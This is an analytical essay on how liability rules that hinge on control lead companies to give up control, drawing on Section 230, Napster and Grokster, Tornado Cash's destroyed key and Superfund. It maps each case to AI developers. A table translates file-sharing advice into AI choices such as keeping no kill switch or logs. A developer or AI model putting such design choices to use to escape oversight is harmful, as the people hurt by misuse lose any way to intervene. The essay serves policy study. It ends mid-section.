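In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping the group by leaving its accounts and posts online. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, without relying on Section 230, because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and the family hadn't identified a legal duty to remove the group. The Court also observed that the platforms seemed to transmit most content without inspecting it, which made it harder to believe that they had knowingly helped with an attack.

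Deleting terrorists' posts would hardly have made Twitter seem more like their accomplice, though a company might conclude that it is safer not to look. The risk comes from finding a dangerous account and leaving it open, since the company then knows whom it is serving. The same reasoning could help a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it offers the same files to everyone and never learns who uses them to attack a hospital. A developer whose staff had flagged the attacker's conversations and done nothing would have a weaker defense.

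The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content unless the service knows about it and fails to act quickly. Under Article 7, a service doesn't lose this protection solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with diligence. That rules out the reasoning in the Prodigy case, but a service that finds something illegal still has to deal with it. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, so they can't choose not to look.

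### Whether platforms moderated less

These decisions establish that the law sometimes gave companies a reason to moderate less. They can't show how many companies moderated less for that reason, because a service that stopped moderating to avoid lawsuits, and succeeded, might never appear in a court record.

The Prodigy rule also lasted less than nine months before Congress replaced it, which gave companies little time to react. Prodigy told the court that it had stopped reviewing every message by hand "long before" the posts about Stratton Oakmont, but Ain noted that it had produced no documents to prove this. The episode shows that a company facing a control test will play down its control in court. It doesn't show that fear of liability led Prodigy to stop, if it did stop, because Prodigy said the reason was the number of messages.

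Vimeo's staff, by contrast, kept promoting and commenting on videos while the record companies suing Vimeo were using that activity against it. Some of the disputed videos date from 2013, more than three years after the companies sued. Curation made the website more attractive, and this was evidently worth the legal risk. One company's example can't settle the question either, but it supports Ain's view that the market will sometimes reward control.

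### Whether AI developers can use these shields

Section 230's first protection applies only to information that someone else provides. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A chatbot composes its answers, so its developer seems at least partly responsible for them. Reason reports that Cox, who helped write the law, agrees that it doesn't protect chatbot output.

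A developer could reply that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training data. The argument is reasonable when a model accurately repeats a source the user asked about, but much weaker when the model invents an accusation.

Fortune reported in October 2025 that no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, but federal judges in California have considered related questions in social media cases. Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a judge held that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), however, the court indicated that a platform might lose that protection for advertisements its AI tools had helped to write or improve. This distinction is good for oversight because it lets a company use AI to check other people's words without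 becoming responsible for them.

In the Florida case against Character Technologies, the court treated a chatbot as a product, but its May 2025 ruling didn't address Section 230, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. AEI, a think tank, reports that the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Her remark concerned the constitutional protection of free speech, which developers may use as another defense. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Congress didn't pass it.

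A German court has gone further. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary that began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. PPC Land (2026) reports that the summary linked two publishing companies to unrelated firms. The first source it cited didn't mention them. The publishers complained on February 2, and a similar summary was still appearing on February 10.

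On May 28 the Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts normally hold a search engine liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply that rule because the summary was Google's own content, with its own words and structure and claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because no other website had made the accusations. Google also lost the protection that European law gives to hosting services, so Article 7 did not protect it.

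The court also took into account that Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, supports the result and compares the summaries to articles by human writers, for which a company would clearly be liable. He estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming that every search produces a summary.

The decision is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal (ASIS International, 2026). But other German courts are moving in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case may bring the question before Germany's highest civil court.

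If a model's output is its developer's own speech, a chatbot developer can't reduce its liability by monitoring less. The court could treat CompuServe like a newsstand because other people wrote what it carried, but a company that ignores its chatbot's answers has still produced them. The same applies to a developer whose agent publishes something defamatory.

A developer that releases its model's weights has a better argument against liability, because another company usually decides to offer the model to the public and controls how it runs. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that company would be the natural defendant. A website that only hosts the weights for download might qualify for Section 230's first protection, since someone else provided the files. Treating output as speech therefore removes one reason for developers to neglect the models they host, but they still have a reason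 to release the weights.

Section 230's good-faith clause could still help a developer that keeps control. If a chatbot developer suspends a user who seems to be planning an attack, and the user sues, the developer could argue that it was restricting access to objectionable material. But if its staff miss the warning signs and the attack goes ahead, the clause does not protect the developer from a lawsuit by the victims.

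## A history of design: file sharing after Napster

The makers of music-sharing software left far more evidence than online platforms did of how they responded to a control test. From 1999 to 2005, record companies sued several of them, programmers released designs with less and less central control, and a lawyer published advice on which kinds of control to remove. Judges at first accepted these designs as a defense, but the Supreme Court then asked whether the companies had intended to promote infringement.

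### Napster's index

Early music websites kept songs on their own servers, which made the sites easy to sue and, as Wu (2003) explains in *When Code Isn't Law*, easy to overload. Napster, which appeared in June 1999, left the songs on its users' computers and kept only a list of them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described how Napster worked in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001). A new user registered with a name and password. Napster's software sent the names of the user's music files to the company's servers, which added them to a searchable index. When someone searched for a song, a server looked for matching file names and sent back the internet address of a computer that had the file. The searcher's computer then connected directly to that computer, so the song never passed through Napster's servers.

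The record companies relied on two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory liability applies to someone who knowingly helps others infringe. Vicarious liability applies to someone who has the right and ability to supervise the infringers and profits directly from the infringement, even without knowing about it.

Napster's website reserved the right to close accounts "with or without cause". The Ninth Circuit treated the power to block users as evidence of control, and held that a company with such a right must use it "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability. The trial judge had also treated Napster's improved methods of blocking users after complaints as evidence against the company, because she considered them close to an admission that it could police its service.

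However, the appeals court described Napster's right to police as limited, or "cabined by the system's current architecture". The servers couldn't read the content of the songs, so Napster only had to police the file names in its index. The judges didn't ask whether Napster should have built something easier to police. On that reasoning, a company with no index would have had much less to police.

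Napster was also likely to lose on contributory liability, because the record industry's trade association had told it about more than 12,000 infringing files. Trying not to know hadn't helped Napster, and a document in which its co-founder Sean Parker mentioned "the need to remain ignorant of users' real names" was part of the evidence that it knew about the infringement.

The ruling was only preliminary, but Wu reports that it led to Napster's bankruptcy.

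### "Total control or total anarchy"

Later that month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2001), a digital rights group, published an essay warning developers that if they were able to supervise users, they could now be liable for failing to police them. The copyright lawyer Fred von Lohmann turned the ruling into ten guidelines in *IAAL* (2001). He was working for EFF by the time he revised them into a list of twelve in *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law* (2003).

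His central advice was to choose "total control or total anarchy". A developer could either build a system that made it easy to monitor users and block infringers, and then do both, or choose a design that would "convince a judge that monitoring and blocking is impossible". The dangerous position was in between, where a company could supervise its users but didn't. An AI developer that hosts an agent and seldom checks on it is in much the same position.

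Von Lohmann didn't tell everyone to give up control, but anarchy was probably cheaper for most of his readers. Monitoring millions of users would have been expensive, and blocking infringers would have driven away many people who came for free music.

He advised them to sell stand-alone software rather than a continuing service, because a service provider can close accounts, while Sony has no control over a video recorder after selling it. He therefore told developers to "let go of any control you may have over your users", including remote kill switches, automatic updates and any contractual right to end someone's use.

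The 2003 list also added separate items on license agreements, automatic updates and customer support, all of which copyright owners had been using in court. They argued, for example, that a company that could update its software remotely could add a filter for infringing songs. If a user reported that the software had acted strangely while he was downloading *The Matrix*, replying could look like helping him infringe, and merely reading the message could give the company knowledge of the infringement.

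The last column of this table gives the closest choices open to an AI developer.

| Advice on file sharing | Legal reason | Closest choice in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sell software, not a service | A service can block its users | Publish weights instead of hosting the model |
| Keep no remote kill switch | It is a form of control | Keep no way to disable copies that others run |
| Avoid automatic updates | They could add filters | Let users keep old versions after a safety fix |
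| Drop the license agreement | A right to end use suggests control | Release the model without conditions on its use |
| Avoid usage reports and customer support | Both can reveal infringement | Keep no logs, and leave questions to user forums |
| Split functions among companies | Each polices only its own part | Train the model, and let others host it and build agents |
| Be open source | Nobody can cut off users | Publish weights and code under an open license |

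An AI developer might make any of these choices for other reasons, such as cost, privacy or a belief in open research, so the resemblance isn't evidence that developers are following von Lohmann's advice. He himself wanted users to be able to refuse updates as much for security as for legal reasons. Some of the choices, such as keeping no logs, could also count against the developer in a negligence case.

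### Designs without a center

Two programmers at an AOL subsidiary released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL stopped the project, but open-source developers continued it. Each computer kept a list of its own files, and the software passed searches from one computer to others, so Gnutella needed no central index. Wu considers this design a deliberate effort to avoid the kind of lawsuit that Napster faced.

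He compares such programmers to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between what a law is meant to achieve and what it can reach. A group that dislikes a law can try to change it, usually by lobbying, or to avoid it. Lobbying takes organization, which music fans lacked, but a few programmers could write software that anyone could use to avoid the law. Copyright owners had traditionally enforced their rights against a small number of companies that distributed copies. If software removed those companies, the owners would have to pursue millions of people at home.

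Removing the central servers made the network worse. In July 2000, thousands of Napster users tried to move to Gnutella, which then crashed and was unusable for more than a month. Nobody could direct traffic to the faster computers or make people contribute. A study that Wu cites found that almost 70% of Gnutella users shared no files, and that the top 1% of sharers provided nearly half of all search responses.

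FastTrack, a network that appeared late in 2000, was a compromise. Faster computers on the network indexed files for slower ones, while a central server handled a few functions. By late 2001, between two and four million people were using it at any given time, many through the programs KaZaA, Grokster and Morpheus.

The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in February 2001. Gnutella and FastTrack had both appeared by then, so their designers could have been responding to the lawsuit but not to the ruling. Gene Kan, a Gnutella developer whom Wu quotes, wrote that the record industry was making programmers aware of "the legal ramifications of their inventions". He wrote that Napster had looked like a good idea a year earlier, but Gnutella now looked like a better one.

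Developers had other reasons to decentralize. A developer that lets its users store the files and supply the bandwidth pays for fewer servers, and a network without a central server has no single point of failure. Some programmers liked the idea for its own sake. Kan called the systems before Gnutella "centralized and boring". StreamCast, the company behind Morpheus, switched from FastTrack to the more decentralized Gnutella because of a licensing dispute, though the move could look like an attempt to avoid legal responsibility.

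Cost and resilience don't fully explain Gnutella's original design, though. Napster had already avoided the cost of storing songs by combining a central index with direct transfers, and it worked well for tens of millions of people. Gnutella gave up the index and performed much worse. I think Wu is right that legal risk was an important reason, but it didn't determine every design choice. The developers of two later Gnutella programs, BearShare and LimeWire, took back some control when the network needed it. They began blocking requests from people who shared nothing, although Wu thought this might make the programs easier to sue.

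### The design wins in court

Film and music companies sued the FastTrack companies in October 2001. Grokster (2003) argued in its appeal brief that it could not control its customers, tell infringing uses from lawful ones, or redesign its product to do so.

The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2004). The copyright owners alleged that over 90% of the files people exchanged were copyrighted. But unlike Napster, Grokster and StreamCast kept no index and could not block individual users. If both companies had closed and switched off their computers, people could have continued sharing files "with little or no interruption".

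The plaintiffs replied that the companies could alter the software to prevent infringement. The judges considered this irrelevant because the software was on other people's computers, and they distinguished changing a program there from deleting a file name from one's own server. They also rejected the argument that the companies were deliberately ignoring infringement, because that would make a company liable only if it had control and refused to use it, and these companies had no control.

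Under this reasoning, the agent developer would be liable despite seldom using its power, while the weights developer would escape.

The companies still had some control. During the StreamCast dispute, FastTrack's owners used a software upgrade to cut StreamCast's users off from everyone else on the network. The judges mentioned this in a footnote but noted that people who refused an upgrade could still share files with one another.

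They also said that the technology was "not simply a tool engineered to get around" the Napster rulings. It lowered the cost of distributing public domain works and music that artists wanted to share. The band Wilco, for example, had offered an album free through file-sharing networks after its record company declined to release it, and the resulting interest led to another recording contract.

### From control to intent

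By then, another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, had been stricter. Aimster, a file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and said it therefore couldn't know what they were copying. In 2003 the court treated this as willful blindness. Under that doctrine, someone who strongly suspects wrongdoing and takes steps to avoid confirming it is legally in the same position as someone who knows. Judge Richard Posner added that if a service has substantial infringing uses, its provider must show that preventing or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately expensive.

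That comes close to asking whether the provider took reasonable care, and a service could no longer win just by arranging not to know. But willful blindness requires suspicion, so it fits a company that encrypts traffic it believes to be illegal better than one that publishes general-purpose software and never learns who uses it. In Grokster, the Ninth Circuit declined to adopt Posner's reading of the law, adding that Aimster, unlike Grokster, had offered no evidence of lawful use.

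The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's Grokster decision in 2005. It didn't rule that the companies had kept too much control or that they should have kept more. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that results, even if the product also has lawful uses. The Court pointed to three kinds of evidence against Grokster and StreamCast:

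- they had advertised to former Napster users
- they hadn't tried to develop filters
- they earned more from advertising when people used the software more

The missing filters counted against Grokster and StreamCast only because there was other evidence of intent. The Court said in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement wouldn't alone be enough for liability if the product had substantial lawful uses. A company that removed its controls and never encouraged infringement could therefore still win. Von Lohmann's 2003 list had already told developers not to promote infringing uses, so the two companies lost largely over conduct he had warned against. The law professor Randal Picker wanted to go further than the Court and apply a harsher test to makers who give up control.

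On remand, the trial court found that StreamCast had induced infringement. Seltzer, in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, asks whether replacing Napster with decentralized programs was "nefarious 'inducement' of infringement or sensible risk management". The 2005 test doesn't fully answer this, because a developer can want to avoid liability without wanting anyone to infringe. A developer with either motive might remove an index, so a court has to look at what else the developer said and did.

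### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it permanently cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills during the same period. A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion.

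In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

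A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the Supreme Court's ruling seems to reject a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), says the ruling upended decades of lower court decisions. A law review article, *Getting Online Copyright Right*, welcomes the change and argues that the theories lower courts had used against internet providers had no coherent basis.

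The decision makes it safer for providers to do nothing about infringement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but only because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that it intended to help infringers. She objected that providers could now serve every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". In her example, a provider could sell a connection without risk to a customer who says another company cut him off after years of piracy. She added that Cox was free to abandon its warnings, and that the majority had made obsolete the safe harbor for providers that remove repeat infringers.

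Monitoring users has also become legally safer. After Napster, a company that kept usage reports or read its customers' messages might learn something that made it liable. Under the Cox decision, such knowledge alone doesn't create contributory liability, so companies have less reason to avoid learning what their users do. Thomas also cited Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that the company hadn't encouraged infringement. Monitoring users may give a company a slightly better defense than ignoring them, although companies that ignore their users will usually win too.

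The Court didn't review vicarious liability, so the Napster rule on control still stands in the Ninth Circuit. An appeals court had already thrown out the vicarious liability verdict because Cox didn't profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. *Cox* reduces companies' incentive to stay ignorant of infringement more than their incentive to give up control. Copyright owners who can no longer rely on a company's knowledge have more reason to argue that it had control, so a company that profits from infringement can still benefit from giving up the power to block users.

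The decision is also about copyright, and copyright owners could still sue an AI developer directly if its model did the copying. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann imagines parties citing the decision in future disputes over AI systems that nobody intentionally designed to stray. An intent requirement would help developers in those disputes whether or not they supervised their systems. But negligence doesn't require intent, so the decision wouldn't block a claim like the hospital family's.

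### How far the lesson reaches

File sharing shows that programmers will accept a worse product partly to reduce legal risk, and that lawyers will tell them which controls to remove. It can't show how often this happens elsewhere, because file-sharing companies had unusually little to gain from control. The Ninth Circuit found that Napster's future revenue depended on attracting more users, and that infringing music helped attract them. Policing the service thoroughly would have made it less appealing, so control had little or even negative commercial value. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that expects to earn little from hosting its models.

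Gnutella's users suffered crashes because nobody ran the network. A published model, by contrast, can work just as well on someone else's computers if they are powerful enough, so poor performance won't discourage its developer from publishing it, though lost revenue might.

Wu doubted that many areas of law could be avoided in the same way. Copyright depended heavily on suing a few distributors, and the public didn't strongly support it. In a 2000 survey he cites, 78% of people who downloaded music didn't consider it stealing. Almost everyone would condemn an attack on a hospital, so an AI developer that made such attacks easier would face more pressure from customers, employees and governments than Grokster did.

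It is also unclear from this history how much additional harm the new designs caused. After the 2001 ruling, Napster had to search its index and block songs that copyright owners had identified. Nobody could do this for all of Gnutella, so copyright owners lost that protection. But people who wanted free music might have found another source anyway, and Wu notes that some argued file sharing helped the music industry.

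Changing the legal rule was easier than restoring control over the software. The Supreme Court could make Grokster and StreamCast liable in 2005, but shutting them down wouldn't have stopped people who already had the software from using it. Courts would face the same difficulty with downloaded model weights if they decided years later that the developer should have kept control.

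## A history of design: cryptocurrency software that no one can change

File-sharing companies could still offer their users an upgrade, but some cryptocurrency programmers have destroyed their own power to change a program that people were already using. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. Because of this choice, American sanctions could not cover the core of the service, but courts in the Netherlands and New York convicted two of its developers.

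### Programs that run on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. On some blockchains, such as Ethereum, the record also holds programs called smart contracts, which can receive coins and pay them out under fixed rules. For example, a contract could hold Ana's coins until March 1 and then send them to Ben. Every computer on the network applies the rule, and no bank has to approve the payment.

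The contract's author decides whether anyone can change its rules later. A common way to allow changes is to use two contracts. People send coins to the first, which looks up its rules in the second. Whoever holds a secret "admin key" can point the first contract to new rules, whether to fix a bug, block a thief or steal all the coins.

An author who doesn't want sole power to change the software can require three of five people to sign any change, or let users vote on it. The author can also destroy the power by assigning it to an address for which nobody has a key. Nobody can undo that, because the network would reject the attempt.

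### Control over other people's money

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that combats money laundering, issued guidance in 2019 on which cryptocurrency businesses are money transmitters. A money transmitter has to register, keep records and report suspicious payments. Under the guidance, whether a company that provides wallets, which people use to hold and send coins, is a transmitter depends on who owns the coins, where they are stored and whether the company has "total independent control" over them. A company is a transmitter if it keeps its customers' keys and can move their coins, but not if it only supplies software and leaves the keys with the customer.

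This control test leaves room for some oversight. Under the guidance, a company doesn't become a transmitter by holding the second of two keys that a customer needs to make a payment. It could refuse to sign a payment that looked like theft, but it couldn't take the coins itself.

FinCEN applied similar reasoning to services that hide the source of coins. Under its guidance, someone who accepts coins and passes them on is a transmitter, but someone who only supplies anonymizing software is not. FinCEN also said that the owners or operators of an automated program that transmits money might be transmitters, but it didn't explain who operates a program that nobody can change.

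### How Tornado Cash gave up its key

Anyone can look up payments on Ethereum, so a shop you pay this way may be able to see what else you own. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched Tornado Cash in 2019 to prevent this. A user puts a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool with many other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which one.

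These proofs depend on numbers generated from random secrets, and anyone who knew all the secrets could forge a proof and empty the pools. In May 2020 more than 1,100 people helped generate new numbers, each adding a secret, so a forger would have needed every person's secret. The developers loaded the new numbers into the core contracts and then assigned their power over those contracts to an address that nobody controls.

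They presented this as a way to make trust unnecessary. Users no longer had to rely on the developers' honesty or worry that a thief would get the key. Semenov later said it would make little sense for anyone to control the service, just as nobody controls Bitcoin.

The change may also have improved the developers' legal position. Someone who could replace the numbers could arguably have taken everyone's coins, which is close to the kind of control FinCEN had described a year earlier. The timing fits a legal motive, but the developers' stated reason was also serious. In May 2023 an attacker took over the voting system that governed other parts of Tornado Cash and stole tokens from it. The attacker couldn't take the coins in the core pools because no one could change the software that held them.

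Gnutella's programmers accepted a worse product when they gave up their central index, but destroying the key made Tornado Cash more attractive to people who wanted privacy. The commercial value of control (v in the worked example) was probably negative for Tornado Cash's developers, so they might have destroyed the key even if no law had mentioned control.

### Sanctions on a program without an owner

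In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. It said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. According to Morgan Lewis (2024), the sanctions banned Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash and listed its website's address and various wallet addresses.

The core contracts kept working, because no one could switch them off. But Circle, the company that issues a digital dollar called USDC, had kept the power to freeze its coins. It quickly froze about $75,000 of them at the sanctioned addresses.

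Six users sued the Treasury. The law the department had relied on lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest, so the case depended on whether the contracts were property. The trial judge ruled for the government. According to the law firm BCLP, the judge held that the organization running Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue.

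The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Property has to be ownable, and the court found that nobody could own these contracts. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) explains that even their creators could not change, remove or control them. Greenberg Traurig (2024) notes that nobody could exclude other people from using them either.

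The decision concerned only contracts that no one can change. If the developers had kept their key, they could have shut people out of the pools, and the government would have had a much stronger argument that the pools were property. Destroying the key therefore protected the pools from sanctions, but it also removed the only way to stop North Korea from using them.

The developers made their choice four years before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain it, though it may influence other programmers now. The ruling also protected the program more than the people behind it. The Treasury had sanctioned Semenov personally in 2023, and the court's reasoning about ownership doesn't prevent the government from sanctioning people. In March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash itself from the sanctions list.

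### The parts that Storm still ran

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm couldn't change the pools, so the prosecutors focused on the parts of the service around the pools.

The founders paid to host the website and could change it whenever they liked. Most customers used it because dealing directly with a smart contract takes technical skill. Prosecutors argued that the founders could have used the website to check who their customers were.

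Another was a network of "relayers", who submit withdrawals for a fee. Without a relayer, a user would need ether at the new address to pay for the withdrawal, and buying it could reveal who the user was. In 2022 the service began requiring relayers on its official list to hold TORN, a token the founders also owned. Prosecutors said the founders expected to profit from this requirement.

In April 2022, after North Korean hackers had stolen about $600 million from a video game's payment system, the founders made the website reject deposits from wallets on the sanctions list. Prosecutors said the founders knew that a thief could easily evade this by first moving the coins to a new wallet. The screening, though weak, became evidence that the founders could screen users and knew why they should.

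Storm's lawyers replied that he had written software for privacy and had no power to stop criminals from using it. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. She held that the criminal law on money transmitting doesn't require control over customers' money, so destroying the key wasn't a complete defense, at least to this charge.

Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the accusation that Storm had failed to register his business and relied on the claim that he had knowingly helped move criminal money. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of the money-transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, and couldn't agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to try him again on the undecided charges.

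The Dutch judges who sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in 2024 reasoned that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built the service so that he could. On this view, a developer is responsible for the decision to give up control and can't use the later inability to intervene as an excuse.

Programmers could conclude from these convictions that they should keep more control and use it well, or that they should publish the contract, run no website, take no fees and leave everything else to others. Storm's conviction makes the second course look safer, because the case against him depended on what he knew and on the business he kept running. Two weeks after the verdict, the Justice Department official Matthew Galeotti said that the department wouldn't bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralized software who had no control over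 users' assets. For future cases, prosecutors had adopted a control test that the judge had rejected.

### The bills on "non-controlling" developers

Several bills would put a similar test into law. The U.S. Congress' *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* is the work of Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden, who also co-wrote Section 230. It would exempt any "non-controlling developer or provider" from being treated as a money transmitter. To qualify, a developer must lack both of the following "in the regular course of operations":

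- the legal right to "control, initiate upon demand, or effectuate" transactions in users' assets
- the "unilateral and independent ability" to do so without a third party's approval, consent or direction

The test concerns power over users' transactions, so most of the evidence against Storm would hardly matter under it.

| Part of Tornado Cash | Could the developers change it after May 2020? | Would it count as control under the Senate bill? |
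|---|---|---|
| Core pools | No | No |
| Website | Yes | Probably not, because it couldn't move anyone's coins |
| Relayer network | Partly, through votes by token holders | Probably not, because each user's proof fixed where the coins went |

If the bill had been law, the money-transmitting charge would probably have failed. The bill wouldn't have blocked the other two charges.

An earlier House bill had a broader exemption that also covered treatment as a financial institution. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, writes that after serious internal debate it supported narrowing the exemption to money transmitting, so that banks, brokers and casinos couldn't use such technology to avoid duties they have for other reasons. Another House bill, H.R. 7332, would make a related change to criminal law. It was before the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie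 (2026).

The Senate exemption's best chance of becoming law was the Clarity Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. In May 2026, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto offered an amendment that Coin Center believed would have gutted the exemption, but the Banking Committee didn't vote on it. The Fraternal Order of Police dropped its opposition to the bill in July after reviewing revised language, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The National Sheriffs' Association kept objecting.

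The Senate failed to advance the bill on September 15, when Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). In early December the former White House adviser Patrick Witt put the chance of reviving parts of it below 50% (Basis Desk, *Patrick Witt*, 2026). Those parts divide authority between two financial regulators, so his estimate is little guide to the developer exemption's chances.

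### Authors, strangers and the power to freeze

Supporters of the exemption say that people who write code shouldn't answer for what strangers do with it. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, points out that the law on money transmitters covers businesses that "accept and transmit" other people's money, and that a programmer who never holds the money doesn't do this. Registration would also achieve little if the programmer couldn't see who was paying or stop a payment. To comply, the programmer might have to add a key, which a thief could then steal.

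The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) makes the critics' case best. According to the letter, responsible platforms will keep the ability to verify users, warn them about scams, report suspicious activity and freeze transactions when the police ask. Others will set up systems that leave nobody able to do these things, and the exemption would free them from the duties of money transmitters. A platform that kept the power to freeze stolen coins could have to pay for registration and compliance, while a rival that destroyed that power would not.

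This criticism is strong when applied to the power to freeze, but weaker for the other items on the list. A developer could put scam warnings on its website, or refuse to serve suspicious wallets there, without gaining control over users' coins. The exemption wouldn't penalize these precautions, though it wouldn't require them. Its wording may also allow some freezing. If three of five independent people must agree to stop a payment, none of them has a "unilateral" ability to do it, and a power reserved for emergencies might fall outside "the regular course of operations". Courts would have to settle both points, and a cautious developer might destroy the key before they did.

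The sheriffs also suggest a test that would be harder to escape. It would cover a business that earns at least $1 million a year in connection with a platform, has employees, tries to increase the platform's use, and either can propose changes to it or had a significant role in developing or operating it. Destroying the key wouldn't exempt such a business, because its role in developing the platform would still count. An unpaid programmer would stay exempt. But a business that had already made its contract unchangeable could do little more than add checks to its website, and skilled criminals could bypass them.

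### How far the comparison with model weights goes

Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as destroying a contract's key, and in both cases the developer can honestly say that it can no longer stop a criminal. But a contract stays as its author left it, in one public place. Investigators can see every coin that enters or leaves the Tornado Cash pools, and exchanges can refuse coins that come from them. Downloaded models leave no such record. People can also retrain their copies, remove the safeguards and share the results, so the number of dangerous variants can grow after the release.

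Copying matters less for a service like Tornado Cash than for an AI model. Anyone can launch a new contract with the same code, but it will hide very little until many people use it, because each deposit is hidden only among the others in its pool. A copied model works just as well with one user as with a million. But someone has to supply the computers that run it, and a large model needs expensive ones. The supplier is often a company that the law can reach, whereas the Ethereum network runs a contract for anyone who pays the fee.

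A developer that regrets a release can also publish a better model with stronger safeguards. Many ordinary users will switch, because models quickly become outdated. Tornado Cash's developers could likewise launch a new contract, but the old pools don't become outdated in the same way, and their users have a reason to stay in the pools that most others use. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards also has little reason to switch, unless the new model is so much more capable that removing its safeguards is worth the effort.

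## Measured effects in other industries

Gnutella and Tornado Cash show how a few programmers responded to the law, but not how companies usually respond. Measuring that takes many companies and a rule that changed for only some of them. American pollution law met both conditions in the 1990s. Judges in different parts of the country read the same statute differently until Congress and the Supreme Court imposed a single reading.

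### Parent companies and polluting plants

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund, makes the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site pay for the cleanup, even if they were careful. Congress passed it in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old landfill at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York.

Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, which is more than many plant owners have. A plant often belongs to a subsidiary, a company owned by a larger one (the parent). Corporate law normally protects a parent from its subsidiary's debts. If a cleanup bankrupts the subsidiary, the public pays the rest unless a court makes the parent liable.

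Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when the Supreme Court made parents harder to reach. Before 1998, as Akey and Appel explain, each federal appeals court used one of three tests:

- **Ability to control:** the parent was liable if it had the power to control the polluter, whether or not it used that power.
- **Actual control:** the parent was liable if the subsidiary didn't act independently, for example because the parent took part in its daily operations.
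- **Veil piercing:** the parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud.

The Supreme Court rejected both control tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). According to Hopkins's 1999 article on the decision, also titled *United States v. Bestfoods*, lower courts had focused on how far the parent controlled the subsidiary, when liability under the statute depends on who operated the plant. A parent is now liable as an operator only if its own people run the plant on its behalf, particularly the work involving waste or environmental compliance. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and monitor its performance without becoming liable.

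### How the study isolated the decision

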